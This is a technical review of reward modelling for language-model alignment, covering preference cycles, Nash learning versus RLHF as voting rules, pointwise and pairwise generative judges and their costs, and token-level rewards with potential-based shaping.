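The case for pairwise models depends heavily on how common cycles are, which the theory does not settle. According to Tsai and colleagues, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that preferences which no scores can represent arise with high probability under one statistical model. But cycles can be rare among sets of three responses even when a large collection of responses almost certainly contains one. If three annotators each ranked three responses at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6 per cent. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so even a rate far below 5.6 per cent would almost guarantee at least one cycle. Real annotators agree more than random ones do, which should make cycles rarer.

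Noise can also create apparent cycles. If three responses are equally good and each pair is judged once, the recorded choices form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. They still do so 15 per cent of the time when Bradley–Terry holds and the better response wins 70 per cent of comparisons between responses adjacent in quality. In the Nash learning experiment, RLHF beat self-play in 51.1 per cent of comparisons, self-play beat the β = 0.5 version in 50.1 per cent, and that version beat RLHF in 50.1 per cent. With margins this small, chance is the most likely explanation for the cycle.

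Standard preference datasets make it hard to separate the two. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each response numerical ratings, so pairs derived from the average rating contain no cycles within a prompt. A pairwise model trained on such data has no cycles to learn. Dong and colleagues found that scores do not exactly fit preferences over jokes and sushi, but a poor fit does not require a cycle, as the 70 per cent example at the start shows. Measuring cycles directly would require many people to judge all three pairs in many triples.

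How a model should handle a preference cycle depends on the cycle's source. If the source is noise, a score model's inability to represent the cycle is an advantage, because the scores average the noise away. If the cycle comes from disagreement between people who are each consistent, averaging hides that disagreement. Individuals may also have cyclic preferences, perhaps because they attend to accuracy in one comparison and tone in another. Psychologists have studied this possibility since at least the 1960s, and "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" leaves the question open.

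### Whether an equilibrium is a fair summary

When people disagree, an equilibrium and a score can favour different responses. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links each method to a voting rule. Without a drift penalty, RLHF follows the Borda count and Nash learning follows maximal lotteries. The Borda count picks the response with the best average position in people's rankings. Maximal lotteries always picks the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one.

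Suppose 51 of 100 people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so Nash learning always gives A. B wins 49 per cent of comparisons with A and all comparisons with C, so its average win rate is 74.5 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for A, and RLHF always gives B. Many would consider B the fairer choice here because nobody ranks it last, while nearly half the people rank A last, though a believer in majority rule would choose A.

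"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" gives an example that favours the equilibrium. Three types of people each have one strong preference, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 31.3, 34.3 and 34.3 per cent of the population, the equilibrium policy produces the three responses 34.3, 34.3 and 31.3 per cent of the time. RLHF produces the same response every time, and would switch to another if the first type became slightly more common than the others.

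This advantage disappears when there is no cycle. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of two responses, RLHF and Nash learning both always give the one that just over half the population prefers, and both switch completely if the majority comes to prefer the other. The analysis leaves out the drift penalty, which makes the choice less extreme. With a 51–49 split, the fitted scores differ by 0.04. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, RLHF chooses the majority's favourite 60 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and 51 per cent with β = 1.

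Kim and colleagues propose making the policy roughly proportional to the share of people who like each response best. Pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on each share. Anyone who prefers B to A cannot have A as a favourite, so the share of people whose favourite is A cannot exceed A's lowest win rate against any other response. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the example with 51 and 49 people, the limits for A, B and C are 0.51, 0.49 and 0, which match the true shares.

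The rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The table gives each method's win rate against a policy that picks films at random. Proportionality is the lowest ratio, across films, of the probability that the policy recommends a film to the share of people whose favourite it is. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means the policy never recommends some people's favourite.

| Method | Win rate against random films | Proportionality |
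|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Nash learning was no more proportional than RLHF, but it was harder to manipulate. A group that misreported its preferences could raise the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. Proportionality lowered the win rate considerably. Kim and colleagues prove that some conflict is unavoidable, because no method can both guarantee proportionality and always choose a Condorcet winner. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on preferences about style, the trade-off was much milder. The proportional rule scored 0.50 for proportionality against DPO's 0.38, and its win rate was 84.0 per cent against DPO's 84.8. A language model grouped the responses in that test, which added noise.

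### Measured gains over training with scores

The evidence that pairwise models produce better policies is weak. In Tsai and colleagues' independent test of DNO, three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent. But each result comes from a single run and is compared only with the untrained starting model, and the training used pointwise ratings. GPT-4o was also the teacher, rated the candidate responses and judged the final test, which may have favoured models trained on its output. In a separate set of runs, removing the teacher's responses, the pairs kept from earlier rounds, or the pairs in which the model's own response won lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. The gains therefore depend partly on how DNO builds its data, which a score-based method could copy.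 The team also tested SPPO, which did worse than the starting model, but they tuned it too little to draw a conclusion.

Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid model, combined with a new training method, reached 44.75 per cent on AlpacaEval and beat SPPO with either Bradley–Terry or the general preference model. The training method changed along with the preference model, so this comparison does not show how much the ability to represent cycles contributed. Their improvement on RewardBench 2, which better isolates the effect of the preference model, is small.

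Published results for two other methods suggest that a pairwise model is not necessary for a high score on AlpacaEval. Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6 per cent for INPO, a game-based method that used a pairwise preference model, and 44.7 per cent for SimPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry. Both started from versions of Llama 3 8B, although SimPO's had already had more training. AlpacaEval is also poorly suited to measuring the benefits of representing disagreement, because a single language model judges the responses. A better test would be to train a scorer and a pairwise model from the same network on the same comparisons, use each to train a policy with the same algorithm, and have a varied group of people judge the results.

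## Pointwise and pairwise judges in use: accuracy, consistency and cost

Many newer reward models are generative judges, also called *generative reward models*, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning before giving a judgement. A pointwise judge gives one response a score, such as 7.5 out of 10, and a pairwise judge gives a verdict on two, such as "A is better". The older kind, the *scalar reward model*, outputs a number directly.

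The critique lets people inspect the reasons for a score, and it can also make the score more accurate. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge with and without critiques. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks was 74.0 per cent with them and 71.6 per cent without. Sampling several critiques of the same response and averaging their scores raises accuracy further, so developers can use more computation to improve accuracy after training has ended.

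### Training judges on preference pairs

Training a pairwise judge is simple because each preference pair already records which response annotators preferred. Developers put both responses into one prompt, sample several written comparisons from the judge, and give a reward of 1 to those that end by choosing the preferred response and 0 to the rest. GRPO then makes the rewarded comparisons more likely.

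Nobody recorded the right score for either response, so a pointwise judge's scores can't be checked directly. The simplest substitute is to judge the two responses separately and give a reward of 1 if the chosen one scores higher. IRPM (intergroup relative preference modelling) makes this signal less noisy by sampling four critiques and scores for each response and comparing every score with the other response's average. Suppose the chosen response gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, an average of 6.5, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 4 and 3, an average of 5. The chosen response's 5 earns −1 because it is not above 5, and the rejected response's 7 earns −1 because it is not below 6.5. The other six scores earn +1. If the annotators marked the chosen response as "much better", its scores must be more than a point above the rejected response's average, and the rejected response's scores must be more than a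 point below the chosen one's, so both 6s also earn −1.

The written reasoning also complicates the Bradley–Terry likelihood. A scalar model gives a response the same score every time, but a generative judge's score depends on which critique it happens to sample, and preference data contain no critiques. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, therefore average over all the critiques the judge might write. Their judge writes a critique c of a response y and then answers the question of whether the response is good. The model is

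p(y) = average of P("Yes" | y, c) over critiques c,

P(A beats B) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)].

This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with log p(y) as the score, but its loss is now the logarithm of a ratio of averages. Suppose two critiques of the chosen response give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and two critiques of the rejected one give 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the predicted probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Averaging the losses over the four combinations of critiques is a different objective and gives 0.48.

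Feng and colleagues' method, Bradley–Terry policy optimisation (BTPO), estimates the gradient of the first loss from samples. It weights each pair by the probability that the judge gives to the wrong order, here 0.33, much as DPO does. Within a response, it weights each critique by its share of the "Yes" probability, so the chosen response's two critiques get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Without the weight on pairs, the accuracy of a judge based on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 81.6 to 62.1 per cent on mathematics.

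Song and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, in which the reward was the average predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The scores spread further and further apart until training collapsed. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, had a similar problem with a judge of generated images, whose scores moved towards the two ends of the scale. As shown earlier, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85 if seven in ten annotators prefer A. This reward has no such limit. With a gap of d, the average win probability is

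0.7σ(d) + 0.3σ(−d) = 0.3 + 0.4σ(d),

which keeps rising as d grows. Both teams settled on rewards that stop increasing once a score clears the other response's average by a set margin.

### The cost of judging 16 responses

If a policy samples 16 responses to a prompt, a pointwise judge needs 16 calls to score them. A pairwise judge needs 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 calls to compare every pair, or 240 if it reads each pair in both orders. The model trained in *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reads all the responses together and returns a score for each, plus a ranking, in a single call.

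Pairwise judging uses more tokens than the number of calls alone would imply, because each call includes two responses instead of one. The table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens, responses of 500 tokens each and 300 tokens of reasoning per call.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one score each | 16 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| Pointwise, average of eight scores | 128 | 76,800 | 38,400 |
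| Pairwise, one order | 120 | 132,000 | 36,000 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 240 | 264,000 | 72,000 |

Judging every pair once thus takes about as many calls as scoring every response eight times. Writing out the reasoning takes up much of the time. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter judge on 1,000 evaluations. It took 16 minutes 52 seconds with written reasoning and 1 minute 19 seconds when it output only its decision.

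Song and colleagues measured the cost of a full training run. All three reward models started from Qwen3-32B and used the same data and hardware. The pairwise judge followed the recipe of RM-R1, an earlier generative reward model.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Judging time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| Pointwise judge (IRPM) | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
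| Pairwise judge (RM-R1) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

The pointwise judge took 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise one but saved 61 hours of policy training, and it would save a similar amount on each further policy. The scalar model took much less time than either.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for each response, so a developer using a pairwise judge must convert its comparisons into scores. The most thorough method compares every pair of responses and scores each response by its share of wins. Other methods use fewer comparisons. They compare each response with a single *anchor* response, or run a knockout tournament and count the rounds each response wins.

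| Conversion | Comparisons | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins over all pairs | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Anchor B, which gets 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchor D, which gets 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rounds won, with A–B and C–D first | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An anchor divides the responses into those better and those worse than itself. A very weak anchor loses to everything, so the policy learns nothing about which of the other responses is best. The knockout always finds the best response if the judge is reliable, but the ranking of the others depends on the draw. In this example, B meets A in the first round and ends up below C. With 16 responses, both shortcuts need 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair needs 120.

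Even the full share of wins loses information. A response that narrowly beats all the others gets the same reward as one that is far better, at least when the judge gives verdicts rather than probabilities. The average share is always one half, so eight poor responses get the same total reward as eight excellent ones. The shares also don't show preference cycles, because they put all the responses on one scale.

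Song and colleagues describe two published ways to avoid comparing every pair of responses. RRM, a pairwise judge, uses a knockout tournament that needs roughly n log n comparisons for n responses, and BRPO uses one sampled response as the anchor. The paper says nobody has measured how much such approximations reduce performance. In its own policy experiment, RRM instead compared each of eight responses with four sampled opponents. The paper bases its claim of a 75 per cent saving on these 32 comparisons against eight calls for IRPM, although judging each pair once would have taken only 28 comparisons.

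### Ranking accuracy on the same training data

Song and colleagues compared the forms most directly by training three versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 preference pairs. They tested each version on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In RM-Bench, the wrong answer may differ only subtly from the right one or have a more attractive style. JudgeBench has 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

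| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pointwise judge (IRPM) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

Both judges clearly beat the scalar model, and their averages are nearly equal. The pairwise judge's lead on RM-Bench may come from seeing two similar answers side by side. In a second comparison, the researchers gave two 8-billion-parameter judges the same number of samples per pair during training. The pairwise judge led at all three sample sizes, by 1.9, 0.9 and 1.4 points.

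Feng and colleagues got very different results. They trained five kinds of model from each of four starting models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on unseen pairs. They ran the pairwise models on each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows accuracies averaged over the four starting models.

| Model | Helpful and harmless | Following instructions | Mathematics |
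|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 68% | 59% | 80% |
| Pairwise, no reasoning | 68% | 51% | 75% |
| Pairwise judge, right-or-wrong reward | 64% | 52% | 51% |
| Pointwise judge, right-or-wrong reward | 57% | 50% | 53% |
| Pointwise judge, BTPO | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Here the scalar model beat both judges trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward, and only BTPO did better. The difference from Song and colleagues' results probably comes more from training than from the choice between scores and comparisons. Feng and colleagues used much smaller models and didn't train them on the required output format before reinforcement learning. Output that breaks the format counts against a judge, though they raised any accuracy below 50 per cent to 50. Formatting can't be the whole explanation, because a released 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which had that training, scored only 55 per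 cent on the mathematics pairs. The paper also gives two BTPO results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, 85.4 and 87.6 per cent, so gaps of a point or two deserve little weight.

One controlled test has compared training on ranked lists with training on pairs. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 ranked lists (equivalent to 173,000 pairs), using lists that each came with a written principle, such as a preference for concise language. The model's accuracy on their own benchmark was 81.9 per cent, but fell to 73.2 per cent when they broke the lists into pairs for training. The benchmark consists of ranked lists, which favours a model trained on lists. The training and test labels also came from the same kind of consensus among language models, although people checked the test labels.

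### Results after policy training

A judge that ranks responses more accurately does not always produce a better policy. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of four reward models on the same prompts and measured the resulting policies' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. The 32-billion-parameter version of RRM ranks responses more accurately than IRPM on RM-Bench (85.4 against 79.6 per cent), JudgeBench (76.0 against 74.6) and RewardBench (91.2 against 87.3). Yet the policy trained with IRPM scored higher on MMLU-Pro than those trained with RRM and with a scalar model, Skywork-Reward. Training with IRPM raised accuracy from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent. One possible reason for RRM's weaker result is that its rewards came from only four comparisons per response.

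RM-R1 was a stronger competitor, but IRPM overtook it by averaging four scores for each response. This used about as much computation as the pairwise judge and raised the policy's score to 56.6 per cent. The reward models were developed separately, with training sets ranging from 21,000 to 420,000 examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pointwise or pairwise judging. MMLU-Pro also has an answer key, so success on it is weak evidence of how well a reward model would work for writing or advice, where developers most need a learned judge.

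Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same 2,000 safety prompts twice, once with their list model and once with a scalar Skywork model. The policy trained with the list model refused slightly fewer harmless requests, and GPT-4.1 rated its writing higher. But the list model also had a written description of the behaviour the researchers wanted, which alone could explain the difference. Feng and colleagues did not train a policy, so BTPO's lead is only in ranking accuracy.

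### Order effects and contradictory verdicts

A pairwise judge may change its verdict when the two responses swap places. Averaging its probabilities over both orders removes this bias but doubles the number of judge calls. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the average is 0.6, only a slight preference for A. If the judge outputs only a verdict and picks a different response in each order, the pair becomes a tie.

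Averaging over both response orders can also hide an order effect in a benchmark. A judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as a judge that guesses. In Feng and colleagues' instruction-following test, the pairwise model without reasoning scored between 50.0 and 53.3 per cent. Those averages could reflect either guessing or a strong order effect, and reporting how often the verdict flips when the responses are swapped would distinguish the two.

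A judge's pointwise scores also sometimes contradict its pairwise choices. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same responses separately and in pairs, and measured how often the two results agreed.

| Model | Agreement between scores and comparisons |
|---|---|
| Seven other models | 46.0% to 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, FairJudge's starting model | 60.6% |
| FairJudge-8B | 65.5% |

Size did not help much, since DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 52.9 per cent. Some of the contradictions may come from ties, because two responses can get the same score even when a direct comparison favours one of them.

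FairJudge can give scores or comparisons and is trained in three stages. It first learns to apply a written rubric from supervised examples. DPO then trains it on pairs of judgements, where the rejected one was influenced by something irrelevant, such as order, length or formatting. Finally, GRPO samples judgements of the same responses in both formats and rewards those that agree. This consistency training seems to improve accuracy as well, although a judge can be consistently wrong. Without it, the model's agreement with human annotators fell from 76.8 to 74.5 per cent. Even after all three stages, the two formats disagreed in about a third of cases.

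A looser hybrid approach trains one model on both pointwise and pairwise judging, without rewarding agreement between the two. Song and colleagues report that J1, a 32-billion-parameter judge of this kind, scored 2.6 points higher than its pairwise-only version.

### Ties, compressed scores and drifting scales

Pointwise judges have no order effect, but they often give two responses the same score. IRPM's 32-billion-parameter judge did so on 8.2 per cent of benchmark pairs, even though it can use decimals on a scale from 0 to 10. The rate was 5.0 per cent on RewardBench and 11.3 per cent on a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Averaging two sampled scores for each response cut the overall rate to 2.3 per cent, and averaging eight cut it to 0.47 per cent.

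Accuracy rose from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent with eight scores. Ties account for only part of this gain. A tie counts as half right, so resolving every tie as accurately as the judge ranked the other pairs would have added about two points. The rest presumably comes from averaging out noise in the scores. Ties do more direct harm in policy training, because a prompt whose responses all get the same reward provides no learning signal for GRPO.

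Ties become more common when a judge uses only a small part of its scale. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, where models rate responses from 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 Nano's scores had a variance of 0.91 and its accuracy was 64.3 per cent. The larger GPT-4.1 had a variance of 1.38 and an accuracy of 82.5 per cent. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest variance of the generative models, at 1.53, and was only 72.8 per cent accurate.

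Song and colleagues object to list models because a response's score may change when the other candidates do. A pointwise judge avoids this problem but doesn't automatically have a fixed scale. IRPM's training rewards only the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't set a zero point for the scores, as with any model trained on pairs. Its scores are comparable between prompts mainly because the rubric in its instructions reserves 8 to 10 for nearly flawless answers and 0 to 1 for useless or unsafe ones.

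### When a score must stand on its own

Some uses need a score that means the same thing for every prompt. A company may want to block any reply below a certain quality, or a developer may want to keep only the good examples from a large collection with one response per prompt. A pairwise verdict alone is not enough for these uses, because the better of two responses may still be unacceptable.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a pointwise scalar model for this purpose without any preference pairs. They took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the last reply. After they had discarded unclear cases, 186,000 replies remained, each with a label from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The model estimates the probability that the label exceeds each of the first three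 levels, and its score is

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give an expected label of 2.6, which is used as the score. A score of 2.6 therefore means the same for a poem as for a piece of code, to the extent that the labels do. On 948 held-out replies to different prompts, WildReward separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than several models trained on pairs. It had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source and method as its training labels.

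The gap between its scores for two responses also indicates how likely its preference is to be correct. The researchers converted this gap into a confidence, fitting the conversion on half of the test pairs. On the other half, confidence differed from actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, an earlier scalar model. Keeping only comparisons with a gap above 0.2 left about half of them and raised accuracy from under 80 per cent to 87 per cent. A developer could send the less certain half to a slower judge or a person.

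Absolute labels have their own errors. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a model trained on those complaints learns to rate refusals as bad. After Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent on pairs where refusing was right, but fell from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent on harmless requests where answering was right.

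A ranking is enough to choose among responses to one prompt. Best-of-n needs only the top response, which a knockout tournament finds among 16 responses in 15 comparisons, one call fewer than scoring each response. Building preference pairs for DPO needs only the best and worst responses. GRPO needs slightly more than a ranking because it also uses the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

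Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. They repeatedly sampled eight responses per prompt from the model, scored them, and trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 per cent with WildReward and to 60.4 per cent with ArmoRM. This method compares scores only between responses to the same prompt, so WildReward's advantage here must come from ranking those responses better.

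## What a token-level reward means

The reward models described so far score complete responses, but a language model generates a response one token at a time. Researchers use "token-level reward" for several different quantities, and the same token can have a positive reward in one sense and a negative one in another.

### One choice or many

In the simpler description of text generation, the policy chooses a complete response to each prompt in a single step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a *contextual bandit*, by analogy with a slot machine whose arms are the possible responses. The DPO derivation given earlier used this description.

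The alternative is a *Markov decision process*, a sequence of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. Here the *state* is the prompt plus every token written so far, since all of that text affects what should come next, and the *action* is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, with no element of chance. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out in *From r to Q* (2024) that a text can never return to an earlier state, so the possible texts form a tree in which only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text.

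Three further quantities describe how well the writing is going. The *value* V(s) is the average total reward still to come if the policy continues from state s. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same average after the policy has chosen token a. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The policy begins "Some say that mixing them is" and continues with "safe" 75 per cent of the time and "dangerous" 25 per cent of the time. After "dangerous", it always adds "It is", making the answer correct. After "safe", it adds "It is not" 60 per cent of the time, which is also correct. The other 40 per cent of the time it stops at "It is", making the answer wrong.

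The value is therefore 0.6 after "safe" and 1 after "dangerous". Before that choice, it is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.7. So "safe" has an advantage of −0.1, even in an answer that ends up correct, because it makes a wrong ending more likely. Writing "not" earns 1, which is 0.4 more than the value after "safe", so its advantage is 0.4. Stopping earns 0, so its advantage is −0.6.

### How standard RLHF mixes the two

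The reward model in standard RLHF treats the response as a single choice, while PPO trains the policy on a sequence of them. The reward for token t is

R_t = −β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token.

A three-token response with a score of 1.2, β = 0.1, and log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 1 has token rewards of −0.05, 0.02 and 1.10. Only the last includes the reward model's score, and the first two come entirely from the KL term. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the KL term gives the policy no information about how to raise the score.

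The score arrives only at the end of the response, but PPO's value function estimates V at every token, which gives each token its own advantage. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The table compares GRPO's advantages with the true ones in the bleach example, once the policy has written "safe". The GRPO figures are for a group with an average score of 0.7 and leave out the division by the standard deviation.

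| Ending | Probability | GRPO, "safe" | GRPO, ending | True advantage, "safe" | True advantage, ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is not" | 60% | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| "It is" | 40% | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

GRPO's average credit for "safe" is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1, which equals its advantage. GRPO's credits for the two endings are each 0.1 too low, so the difference between them is unchanged. A response-level reward gives the right credit on average, but any single sample is noisy because each token's credit also depends on how all the other tokens were sampled. This noise matters more in a response of several hundred tokens. PPO can remove much of it if its value estimates are accurate, though *IAPO* (2026) notes that the extra network adds complexity and may overfit.

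### Four meanings of "token reward"

A token-level reward can be part of the training objective itself. The KL penalty is one example, and a fixed penalty per token for length is another. Correctness is also part of the objective, but a grader usually can't judge it until the answer is finished, so its reward naturally goes at the end.

A token-level reward can also be an *advantage*, the change that a token makes to the expected final score. Advantages depend on the policy. If the policy always wrote "not" after "safe", both words would have an advantage of zero.

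An *attribution* divides the score that a finished response received among its tokens. One common method, the Shapley value, hides all the tokens, reveals them one at a time, and averages each token's effect on the score over every possible order. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the text "I like apples", which scores 2.1, divided into shares of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. In the answer about bleach, suppose the reward model gives 1 when it can see both "safe" and "not", and 0 when either is hidden. Whichever of the two words is revealed second raises the score from 0 to 1, and each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

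Finally, a token reward may come from a *human label* on a stretch of text. An annotator might mark "It is not" as correct and leave the first sentence unmarked. The label applies to the whole phrase and does not divide the credit among its three words.

| Meaning | "safe" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at the end | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
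| Human label | None | Correct | Not defined |

The advantages add up to the final score minus the 0.7 expected at the start. The attribution for "safe" depends on a word that comes later. If the answer had stopped at "It is", the score and the attribution for "safe" would both have been 0, but the advantage for "safe" would still have been −0.1.

### Why a response-level label does not determine token rewards

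If a response's score is the sum of its token rewards, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the sum. Suppose a chosen response has three tokens and a total reward of 1, and the rejected response has a total of 0. The token rewards could be (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) or (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). All three give the chosen response a 0.73 probability of winning and a loss of 0.31. More comparisons between complete responses would not distinguish between sets of token rewards that give every response the same total.

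*Potential-based shaping* explains why this ambiguity need not change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ(s) of the state, called a potential, and add its change to each reward. With no discounting of later rewards, the new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

R′ = R + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

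Over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total changes by Φ(end) − Φ(start). The starting potential depends only on the prompt, so it cannot favour one response over another. The final potential has to be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes for tasks of finite length. Starting from (0, 0, 1), two potentials produce the other allocations:

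| Φ at the start and after each token | Added to each reward | Resulting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | +1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0 | +0.2, +0.5, −0.7 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |

A response that shares the first two tokens but ends badly and scores 0 has the same potentials at those tokens. In the last row, its rewards would be 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, which still add up to its score because the final token's negative reward cancels the earlier credit.

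Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policy, and that no other added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a version for policies that balance reward against randomness, in settings like text generation where each action has a deterministic effect. The reverse also holds for text. If two token reward functions depend only on the text so far and agree on the total for every complete response, the cumulative difference between them is a potential, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response.

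A bonus that is never offset breaks the guarantee. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per token would add 30 to the total reward for a 300-token response but only 5 for a 50-token one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer sequences.

### Same optimum, different learning

A theorem in *Reward Shaping* shows that, for any policy, shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s, a) by Φ(s). The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), so it doesn't change, and all three allocations would train the policy identically if the advantages were exact.

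In practice, algorithms have to estimate advantages, and the allocations differ in how easy they make this. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several algorithms, adding shaping rewards has the same effect as starting the estimates of Q at the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a misleading one slows it down because the algorithm has to correct its initial estimates. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that when rewards come late, methods that update each estimate from the next one can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay.

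The ideal potential is the value function. Each token's reward then equals its advantage, and the expected reward from later tokens is zero. In the bleach example, "safe" immediately gets −0.1 and "not" gets 0.4. But finding that potential requires solving the credit assignment problem.

Even this ideal reward does not remove noise from an algorithm that adds up all the later rewards. From "safe" onwards, the sum is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 or −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7, the same two numbers as GRPO's. The reward helps only when the algorithm gives nearby rewards more weight, as PPO can by combining them with value estimates. Koo and colleagues found that token-level attributions sharply reduced the error of PPO's value function. Part of that drop may occur simply because assigning some of the score to earlier tokens leaves less of it to predict.

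### Rewards that depend on later tokens

The shaping theorem does not directly cover an attribution for "safe" that depends on whether "not" follows, because that attribution is not a function of the text so far. Two published proofs overlook this. Chan and colleagues divide the final score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each token. They define the potential as the score multiplied by the sum of the weights so far, but the score and the weights come from the finished response. Their notation implies that the beginning of a response determines the rest, which is true when the policy always picks its most probable token but not when it samples at random, as it does in reinforcement learning. Koo and colleagues' proof for Shapley-style attributions has the same gap.

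Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that dividing a sequence's reward among its steps preserves the optimal policies if each sequence's total stays the same, even if the shares depend on later events. Chan and colleagues' basic formula doesn't meet this condition, because it adds the shares to the original final score and so doubles every total. Under RLHF's drift penalty, this has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β. Their weighted version keeps each total the same by reducing the final score by the amount shared out.

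The theorem doesn't guarantee that a standard algorithm will find the optimum. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that the token cannot affect earlier rewards. With Shapley attributions, writing "not" raises the total from 0 to 1, but half of that point goes to the earlier token "safe", so PPO credits "not" with only half the reward it should. If a rule gave the whole point to "safe", writing "not" and stopping early would both earn nothing from then on, and PPO would get no signal favouring the correct ending. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that shares based on later information tend to have high variance. They prefer to predict the final score after every step and use the change in the prediction as the reward.

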